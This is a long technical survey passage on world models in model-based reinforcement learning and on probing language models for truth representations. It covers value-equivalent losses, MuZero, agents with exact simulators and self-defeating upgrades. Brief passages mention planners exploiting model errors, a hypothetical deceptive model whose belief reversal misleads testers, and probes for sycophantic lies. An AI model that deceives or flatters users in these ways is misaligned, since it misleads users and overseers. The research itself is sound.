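Training on likelihood leads the model to learn the billboard's rule, because the billboard is harder to predict without a rule and so learning it raises the likelihood more. But the agent then goes to the left door every day and finds it locked one day in ten. More data would not help, because the model has room for only one rule. A larger model could learn both, which would remove the conflict.

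### Model exploitation

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans that the model overestimates. This can happen even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth 50 points, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest prediction will be about 75 on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 89, so a more thorough search increases the overestimate. If the list also included a plan worth 60 whose value the model predicted perfectly, the planner would almost certainly choose a plan worth 50 instead.

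A model with a low average error can still lead to a bad decision if it greatly overrates one option. In an example adapted from Jiang, an agent chooses left or right 20 times, and earns 1 point if its last choice is left and nothing otherwise. A model predicts the reward correctly for every sequence except 20 rights in a row, for which it predicts 100 points. That sequence would come up about once in a million random tests, so the mean squared error of the predicted rewards is only about 0.01. But a planner that compares every sequence will choose 20 rights, because its predicted reward is the highest, and earn nothing. A cruder model might predict 0.8 when the last choice is left and 0.2 when it is right. Its mean squared error is higher, at 0.04, but a planner using it earns the point every time.

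The training data seldom cover the plans a planner chooses. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a version of the simulation lemma for models trained on likelihood. Its error bound has a second term that grows as the agent's policy moves away from the policy that collected the data, which the agent's policy must do to improve on it.

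A common remedy is to reduce the predicted reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones and penalises the policy for relying on unrealistic ones. It also deliberately makes the model inaccurate by training it to favour outcomes with high rewards. Under this objective, the best model gives each possible course of events a probability proportional to its true probability times its reward. If a bet pays 3 or 1 with equal probability, that model predicts a 75% chance of 3. The penalty offsets this optimism when the agent evaluates a policy. In simple simulations, the optimistic model helped the agent explore.

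### Training a model to predict values

Other methods change what counts as an error. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call training on likelihood "an overkill", because it ignores the decision that the model is for. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, penalises a model only for getting the expected value of the next state wrong. For a given state and action, the loss is

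$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P^*(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|^2,$$

which is the square of the bracketed expression in Jiang's formula.

Nobody knows the right value function $V$ before the agent has learned to act. The original method takes a set of possible value functions and uses whichever one makes the loss largest. This protects against the worst case but is hard to calculate. *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) instead uses the planner's current estimate of $V$. The agent trains the model using that estimate, uses the model to improve the estimate, and repeats. Farahmand also points out that in the extreme case where every state is equally valuable, the loss is zero for every model, however inaccurate, because no prediction could change the expected value.

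Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. It uses a calculation called the Bellman operator,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

This gives the expected worth of state $s$ if the agent takes one step with policy $\pi$ and the function $v$ gives the worth of the state it reaches. Running the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions gives $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$. For a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

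$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

When a model cannot meet this condition exactly, training can minimise the sum of the differences, $\sum_{\pi}\sum_{v}\|\mathcal{T}_\pi v-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\|$.

Suppose an action leads to a red room with probability 0.2, a blue room with probability 0.3 and a green room with probability 0.5. If the red and blue rooms are each worth 10 and the green room is worth nothing, the true expected value is 5. Any model that gives the green room a probability of 0.5 is value equivalent, even one in which the red room never occurs. If the model must also be value equivalent for a second value function, in which only the red room is worth anything, it must give the red room a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.3 for the blue room, so only a model with the true probabilities meets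 both requirements.

Each new value function adds an equation that the model has to satisfy, unless the earlier ones already imply it. New policies do the same, because a model can be wrong about an action that no policy in the set ever takes. For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Grimm and colleagues show that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions leave at most

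$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

dimensions of freedom in the transition probabilities. With 100 states, four actions and four independent policies, ten value functions leave up to 36,000 dimensions, and 100 leave none. If the sets cover every policy and every value function, the true model is the only one that qualifies. (An agent with many goals needs more value functions, which bears on a later question about what such agents must learn.)

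Grimm and colleagues also prove that training on likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the available models include one. They compared the two kinds of training on small tasks, using models of limited capacity. Value-equivalent training led to better policies at every capacity tested when agents had to navigate four rooms or catch a falling object, especially at the lowest capacity. This fits the example of the lamp and the billboard. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), develops a version of value equivalence that requires only the correct long-run value of each policy, so it needs no separate set of functions.

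### What MuZero's model learns

DeepMind's program MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level with a model of this kind. It turns the current position into an internal encoding. For each possible action, its model predicts the reward and the next encoding. Other parts of the network use an encoding to estimate the position's value and to suggest promising actions. These suggestions are called the policy prior. A search then tries sequences of actions in the model, concentrating on those the prior favours.

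In training, MuZero takes a segment of a recorded game and runs its model through the same actions. The loss compares the predicted rewards with the real rewards, the predicted values with later, better estimates, and the suggested actions with the output of the search. The loss doesn't require the model's encoding to match the next position, or even to contain enough information to redraw the board.

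*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 80 agents on a cart-and-pole task, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted total rewards accurately over short sequences of actions, but errors grew with length, even for actions the agent would likely choose, and were larger for actions it was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner cannot easily discover a good policy if its model predicts that the policy is bad.

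He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the network's value estimates with simulated play inside the model. The search failed completely on the moon landing and Breakout. It partly worked on the cart and pole, but did much worse than the same search using the true rules. With the prior restored, planning gave a limited improvement over the prior alone in two of the three tasks. In another cart-and-pole test, the prior led the search towards action sequences whose values the model predicted more accurately.

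MuZero can therefore play well with a model that is wrong about unfamiliar behaviour, because its search mostly stays close to familiar behaviour. Staying close also limits how much MuZero can improve by planning. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by making the network better at representing values and policies. They studied only three tasks, none of which involved chance, and later versions of MuZero use additional training signals.

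### Corrections for chance and for deep networks

When chance plays a part, a wrong model can have a lower MuZero loss than the true one. In another of Jiang's examples, an agent enters room A or room C with equal probability. Going left earns 1 point in A and nothing in C, while going right does the opposite. The true model predicts by drawing a room at random, which often isn't the room the agent entered. With random actions, its predicted reward is therefore wrong half the time, and its average loss is 0.5. A wrong model always predicts a third room, B, where either action earns half a point. Its average loss is only 0.25. But it predicts that a policy of going left in A and right in C earns half a point, when that policy actually earns 1 point every time.

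*λ-models* (2023) had already shown that MuZero's joint training of model and values is biased in such environments, even when the true model is available. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the loss. When a model predicts by random draws, the expected value-aware loss includes an extra term, the variance of the predicted values, so training favors a model that predicts too little variation, as it did in the four-legged robot's simulator. They correct the loss by estimating this variance from several of the model's draws and subtracting it.

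The corrected loss is suitable for training the model but not for learning the value of each separate state, because it constrains only the average over possible next states. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend learning the values by a standard method. In their experiments, correcting a MuZero-style loss clearly improved the control of simulated humanoids but made less difference for simulated dogs. They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. MuZero's original model is deterministic, so it avoids the variance problem.

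Value-aware losses also brought smaller gains with deep networks than expected from the theory. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a compromise that keeps the ordinary squared error but rescales it by how steeply the estimated value changes. A centimetre of error would then count more at the edge of the table than in the middle.

Many recent systems also train the model for accuracy by adding a loss for predicting the next encoding, regardless of that encoding's value. This gives the model something to learn before the value estimates are any good, which is especially useful when rewards are rare. Voelcker and colleagues found that their agents needed such a loss to make any real progress on the humanoid tasks.

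### The price of fitting a model to one use

A model can be value equivalent for one task and useless for the next. A model that never predicts the red room works perfectly while the red and blue rooms are worth the same, but fails once somebody wants something from the red room. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their grid. In a second task, the colour that had been a distraction determined which of two goals was correct, and going to the wrong one ended the attempt. Some models changed places in the ranking although their total errors had not changed.

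Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured what such a model leaves out. The experiment used images that depended on four slowly changing quantities and also contained a conspicuous distraction. A simple statistical method could recover most of the variation in the four quantities from the images ($R^2$ about 0.85, where 1 is perfect). Vakalis then trained models similar to DreamerV3 and applied the same kind of method to their internal states. It recovered almost nothing about the four quantities when the training target was a single value ($R^2 = 0.10$), but most of their variation when all four were targets ($R^2 = 0.765$). The number of quantities a model retained matched the number of independent targets it was trained on, from one to four.

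The loss was a single number in every case, so a model can learn several things from a value-based loss if the values depend on the world in different ways. A model may also learn a quantity in another way, such as by reconstructing images or remembering earlier observations, and Vakalis found that a single reward did not then prevent the model from retaining that quantity.

Engineers who know how they will use a model can include every intended task in its training. If they leave one out, the value-equivalence loss does not show what the model is missing. The model without a red room has zero loss on the original task, but an ordinary accuracy test would reveal its error the first time the agent entered the red room.

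## Can a perfect component fail to help?

Removing every error from a world model doesn't guarantee a better agent. The agent still has to consult the model at the right moments, understand its predictions and act on them. Other parts of the agent may also have adapted to the old errors, in which case correcting those errors can make the whole agent worse, at least until engineers retrain those parts.

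### Agents with an exact simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, reaching a target in an indoor scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment. An agent could try a move in the copy, receive images of the result, and then decide what to do in the original. The copy followed the same rules, so prediction error could not explain a failure.

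Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no simulator and its instructions did not mention one. In the second, the instructions described the simulator and made its use optional. In the third, the instructions required the agent to simulate its actions before carrying them out. The table gives each agent's success rate across the four tasks and how often it used the simulator when this was optional.

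| Agent | Hidden | Optional | Forced | Episodes with a simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
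| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

When using the simulator was optional, six of the nine agents did worse, two did slightly better and one did the same. When agents were forced to use it, all nine did worse. The paper's abstract reports that performance fell by up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick's success rate fell by 8 percentage points even when simulation was optional.

The abstract also says that some agents ran simulations in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from a separate set of multiple-choice questions about images, on which five of the agents almost never used the simulator. These questions had no environment to copy, so the video model Wan2.1 generated images from the agent's written request. No agent's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point when simulation was optional. Wan2.1 sometimes produced flawed images, so these results could reflect a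 poor simulator, poor use of it, or both.

### How much of the decline was misuse?

Part of the decline in the forced condition came from the rules of the test. Every episode ended after 15 turns, and each simulation used up a turn. On the navigation task, GPT-4o-mini used about 14 turns per episode on simulations, which left less than one for real moves, and its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. It simulated far more than its instructions required, so it used the simulator badly. But even an agent that simulated once before each real turn would have had only seven turns left for real moves.

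The frozen lake usually takes fewer turns to cross, and the simulator seems to have helped the strongest agent there. GPT-5 succeeded in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% when using it was optional and 91% when using it was required. With only 64 episodes per condition, chance may account for some of the gain.

The agents' instructions also described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative". This was misleading because the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, and it gave the agents a reason to discount correct predictions.

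According to the abstract, agents misused about 15% of the simulated futures. The closest figure in the detailed results is the share of interactive episodes in which an agent succeeded without the simulator but failed when it was available. That share averaged about 14%, compared with 11% for episodes that changed from failure to success. Many of these changes were not caused by simulation. On the navigation task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 episodes, yet 15.7% of its episodes changed from success to failure and 15.3% from failure to success.

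The average net loss of about three percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the harm than 15%. The longer instructions may have caused part of that loss. Qian and colleagues did not test this with a placebo, such as the shuffled shop policies that Zhang and colleagues used. The results are still good evidence that these agents gained little from perfect predictions, which should have greatly helped an agent that could use them.

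### When to simulate, how to read the result and how to act on it

Qian and colleagues divide the agents' failures into three kinds. An agent can simulate at the wrong time or the wrong thing, for example by checking a step on the ice that is obviously safe but not the risky one after it. It can misread the result, overlooking that the figure in the image has fallen into a hole. Or it can read the result correctly but act on it badly, perhaps by repeatedly simulating a safe path instead of taking it.

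To see which failures were common, the researchers examined 60 cases by hand and listed eight reasons why simulation hurts and eight why it helps. GPT-4o then labelled all the cases, and its main label matched the human one in 82% of those 60. In the interactive tasks, loops of repeated actions and excessive planning were especially common. On the visual questions, vague requests produced ambiguous images, which confused the agent. The labels are only a rough guide, because GPT-4o had to choose a reason for every case, including any whose outcome changed by chance.

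Agents also tended to simulate a single guess and look for confirmation. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make the agent more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents instead simulate several possibilities and compare them.

Agents can fail to use correct information even when they don't have to ask for it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks. In 97.54% of runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that returns the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.53% of runs. On a set of command-line tasks, when the model had seen a solution file, it used the file in 18% of runs at low reasoning effort and 46% at high. Some agents may have left the solutions alone because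 using them looked like cheating, but instructions to investigate every file raised both the use of the solutions and the success rate.

Search agents provide a cleaner test, because using a relevant document is part of their job. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). Putting a decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an irrelevant passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of turns and gave no answer in 19 of 51 episodes.

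Search can still be the main limit on an agent's accuracy. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on 366 questions for which some found the key evidence and others didn't. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they found it and 2.2% when they didn't. Better search would probably be a great help to agents that miss the evidence.

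### A planner adapted to an overconfident predictor

A correct component can also fail to help because the rest of the agent was built to compensate for an incorrect one. Suppose an agent travels each day by a mountain road or a valley road. The valley road always has a 0.60 chance of success. The mountain road's chance depends on the weather, and clear, foggy and windy days are equally common. The agent's predictor always overestimates the mountain road's chance, so engineers made the planner subtract 0.30 from each prediction.

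| Weather | True chance on the mountain road | Overconfident prediction | The same after subtracting 0.30 | Correct prediction after subtracting 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Foggy | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Windy | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With the overconfident predictor, the agent takes the mountain road only on clear days and succeeds 66.7% of the time. The discount helps because without it the agent would take that road every day and succeed 60% of the time.

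The engineers then install a perfect predictor but leave the discount in place. Every adjusted prediction is now below 0.60, so the agent always takes the valley road, and its success rate falls to 60%. If they also remove the discount, the agent takes the mountain road on clear and windy days and succeeds 70% of the time. An engineer who tested the new predictor only with the old planner would have rejected it, even though it could make the agent succeed more often than it ever had.

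### Improvements that made systems worse

Researchers were studying this problem well before language-model agents. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined a system that wrote captions for images. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised, a language model turned the words into possible captions, and a reranker picked the best one. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked other people to judge the captions.

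Before any corrections, 57.8% of 1,000 captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector alone raised this to 68.0%, the language model alone to 59.3%, and the reranker alone to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The separate gains total 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so on average the components interfered with each other less than the individual failures might suggest.

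Some corrections made captions worse. In one case the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people corrected the list, the system wrote a caption about a person, because its language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven images that could be due to chance.

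In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether such harm can persist after engineers retrain the rest of the system. They call an upgrade a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model more accurate but makes a later model worse, even after the later model is retrained on the new outputs. The mountain-road example doesn't meet this definition, because removing the discount solves the problem.

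Wu and colleagues divide a later model's avoidable error into three parts:

$$\text{avoidable error} = \text{upstream error} + \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}.$$

Upstream error is the error that would remain even if the later model made the best possible use of its inputs. It can grow if the upgrade improves accuracy where the later model doesn't need it and reduces accuracy where it does. Approximation error grows if using the better inputs requires a more complex model than the engineers allow. Estimation error grows if the later model would need more training data to learn how to use them. When several models supply the inputs, an upgrade can also remove useful information, as when one detector improves by making the same predictions as another and no longer provides information of its own.

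The paper's main experiment used a detection system with a pair of cameras. One model estimated disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images, which indicates how far away the object is. Other models used these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the disparity model lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but a retrained car detector's average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new version was more accurate at short distances but less accurate at long ones, where most of the cars were.

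The results for pedestrians had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate. Yet switching to that model lowered one detector's average precision from 34.42 to 27.64. Wu and colleagues had trained the detector on pedestrians at every distance, and noisier data on distant ones probably made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, its average precision was higher with the new disparity model (34.20) than with the old one (30.53).

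With perfect disparity values, car detection rose to 68.06 and pedestrian detection to 55.19. A small improvement in a component can therefore harm a system even when a perfect version would help it greatly. Oracle substitution measures the potential gain from a perfect component, but it does not show that every smaller improvement will help.

Some methods for building AI systems still assume that a better component will help the whole system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), for example, chooses a language model for each module, and its analysis assumes that a better model in one module never harms the other modules or the system as a whole.

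### Correcting one module of a language-model agent

In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) looked for the same effect in agents that handle requests from a shop's customers. Each agent has four modules, and each module is a separate call to a language model. The first rewrites the request, the second plans, the third (the router) picks a tool, and the fourth writes the reply. Yoon and Kim replaced each module's output with that of a stronger model and found that the router contributed most to the agent's failures.

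They then tried to improve the router by adding five examples of serious mistakes and their corrections to its prompt. Their failure index, where lower is better, rose by 0.24 for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and by 0.68 for one built on Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout. Similar examples for the module that rewrites requests lowered the index for all three agents, although the improvement for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant by itself.

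Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the router's usual errors, so changing the router disrupts them. In a separate test, later modules in the two agents that got worse had seemed to compensate for errors much more often than those in Llama 4 Scout, but three agents are weak evidence. Alternatively, the five examples may have led the router to choose worse tools. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model made almost no difference, so the harm may be specific to repairing the router with examples.

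### Retraining the rest of the agent

If an agent does worse after a component is upgraded, engineers have a good reason not to use the new component in that agent as it stands. The component may still be accurate, and it may be useful in another agent. Engineers can retrain or adjust the rest of the agent and repeat the comparison. If the new component then does better, as the perfect predictor did once the discount was gone, the old agent had adapted to the old component's errors. If it still does worse, the new component may lack something the task requires, or the other parts may be too simple or have too little data to use it.

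A fair comparison also retrains the agent with the old component. If engineers retrain it only with the new one, any gain may come from the extra training. Wu and colleagues' pedestrian results show how much training can matter. With the first detector, the old disparity model scored 34.42 with training on pedestrians at all distances, about the same as the new model with training on nearby pedestrians (34.20). With a second detector, the best combination used the new disparity model.

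An agent that ignores or misreads correct predictions may need training in how to use them. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) trains agents to consider imagined futures when they choose an action. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) adds a policy that decides whether to simulate and how much. *Seer* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a separate evaluator that compares the predicted results of its options. Changing how the agent receives a prediction may also help. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, found that causal knowledge was useful when agents received it in a form they could act on when making a decision.

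Retraining an agent for task success doesn't always teach it to use what it is given. Engländer and colleagues compared a model trained on AppWorld's own tasks with one trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. The AppWorld-trained model completed more AppWorld tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but used the solution it was offered less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts at each task, it solved slightly fewer (65.8% against 69.0%).

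## What can be tested when the world model is not a separate part?

Wu and colleagues could replace a disparity model and measure the effect because it was a separate program. A language model that acts as an agent often has no separate world model to replace. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that consult a separate simulator from agents in which one language model both predicts what will happen and chooses what to do. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls language models implicit world models, because they learn about the world by predicting text, and their training objective does not explicitly represent actions.

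When the world model is not a separate part, a tester has to find it or infer it from behaviour before judging its accuracy. Probes read facts from the model's internal activity. Interventions change that activity to see whether behaviour changes. Behavioural tests use only the outputs and check whether they all fit one coherent world.

### Probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list, using information from earlier tokens. The final list for the last token determines the probability of every possible next token.

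A probe is a small, separate program that tries to recover a fact from these numbers. To build one, a tester collects true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and runs each through the model. The tester records the numbers $h$ at one layer, usually for the last token, and trains the probe to predict whether the statement is true. The simplest probes are linear:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}.$$

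Training chooses the weights $w$, which define a direction in the space of possible activity. The further a statement's activity lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies it as true. The tester then tries the probe on new statements, often scoring it by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

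A probe can score almost 1 without detecting truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But at layers 4 to 10, they scored about 0 on statements containing "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

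### Interventions

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe has found. The tester runs the model on a prompt, shifts its internal activity along the probe's direction, and compares the output with the output without the shift. The tester should also try a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a test in which a model reads that it is raining and that someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model normally recommends the umbrella. The tester then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas.

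### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly correct on questions whose answers the model should have learned. Testers need questions with settled answers, but on those questions truth often coincides with something else, such as what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that other researchers trained for accuracy alone. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences were added. Poulis and colleagues' results suggest that for simple facts this failure occurs in the early layers. They also found that probes were much less reliable when judging a statement required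 several steps of counting or arithmetic.

Coherence means that the readings obey logic and probability, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. As with the consistency checks for forecasters, testers don't need to know the right answers, but readings can pass and still be false. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested whether 21 models gave coherent probabilities when questions were negated, combined or given different options. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A program that ignored the input and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy was no better than chance. It still broke some rules. For example, with three options it gives two of them a combined probability of 2/3, but if the tester merges those two, it gives the merged option only 1/2.

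Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, a tester could not trust a probe on questions whose answers nobody knows. But uniformity is not sufficient, because a probe that detected sentence length would also work equally well on every subject. Uniformity also depends on the tester's methods, since a better method may find a common pattern where a simple one finds none.

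In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked well on all of them. So the model did not necessarily lack a common pattern just because the narrower probes failed.

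Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) were less optimistic in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Across 16 models, common probes gave no reliable direction for truth that carried over between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. The tests included statements about invented places, which are neither true nor false, so a probe that can only label statements true or false has to misclassify them. The models' activity contained a separate signal for these statements.

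The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation in the way an agent relies on a belief. Use alone isn't enough either, because models use many representations that have nothing to do with truth. If a tester changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should follow the word with "is" instead of "are", but grammatical number is not a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to representations of emotion. It finds the strongest evidence for use, but no equivalent of accuracy, because there is no fact for an emotion to match.

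Testing whether a model uses a belief requires some understanding of the whole model. Suppose a bridge is closed, and a tester reverses a model's belief about it. An honest model will now wrongly say that the bridge is open, while a deceptive model, which used to say it was open, will now correctly say that it is closed. The tester therefore can't predict the right result without knowing the model's goal. This makes a test of use a kind of end-to-end test, and as with an ablation, another part of the model may compensate for the change.

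### Information that the model does not use

A probe can accurately read information that has no effect on what a program does. Suppose a program advises people whether to carry an umbrella. One of its internal numbers is 1 when rain is coming and 0 otherwise, but no later calculation uses that number. The program recommends an umbrella every day from October to March. A probe of the number would predict rain perfectly, yet switching it between 0 and 1 would not change the advice.

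Ying and colleagues found a possible case of this in real language models. Some directions in the models' activity distinguished true from false statements in every domain they tested. The best of these was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. Other directions worked in only one domain. They then shifted the activity of Llama-3.1-8B along both kinds of direction and gave it 1,024 factual questions. On average, shifts along the narrow directions raised the probability of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one by about 5%, while shifts along a general direction lowered it by about 7%.

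Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrow ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use. The evidence is modest because the effects are small and the general direction did change the answers slightly, unlike the unused number in the umbrella program. The general direction also mixes information about facts with information about sycophancy, while the test covered only facts.

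*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference between what a probe can detect in a model and what the model's answers show. The study gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of 400 patients, of whom 144 needed urgent attention. The model's answers identified 65 of the 144, or 45%, while a probe of its internal activity separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the 45% depends on how readily the model labels a case urgent, while AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks urgent cases above harmless ones. The paper nevertheless describes the difference as a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour.

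The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only which collection a case came from would score about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes. They identified 3,695 patterns of activity associated with urgent cases and set the 20 strongest to the levels typical of cases that the model had caught. This changed no verdicts, but neither did adjusting random patterns in the same way, so the intervention may have been too weak. Shifting the model's activity strongly along another direction corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

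Other studies have found similar limits. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) used probes that almost always detected when somebody had corrupted an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic, but the probes were no use for predicting whether the model's final answer would be right. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) fed a probe's reading back into models' outputs to help them reject misleading questions. This worked in seven models, but it also made them less accurate on ordinary questions.

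### Directions from an incoherent map

Behavioural tests don't require access to a model's internal activity, but simple ones are easy to pass. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, chooses a legal move in more than 99% of positions and so appears to know the rules.

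The scoring method can also make a model seem to prefer the truth. Suppose half the answers to a problem in the training data are correct, and the wrong half takes ten equally common forms. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison with a single wrong one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. In the largest of the main models, the correct solution won 87.4% of such comparisons. When Krestnikov counted all possible wrong answers together, the correct solution had only 59.0% of the probability.

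Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that cover moves further ahead, and applied them to networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". The networks almost always produced a legal next move, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activity at least 91% of the time.

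The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation possible after one must be possible after the other, so the test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations for both. The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network accepts the continuations possible after only one of them. The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move and let it continue from there.

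| Routes used for training | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

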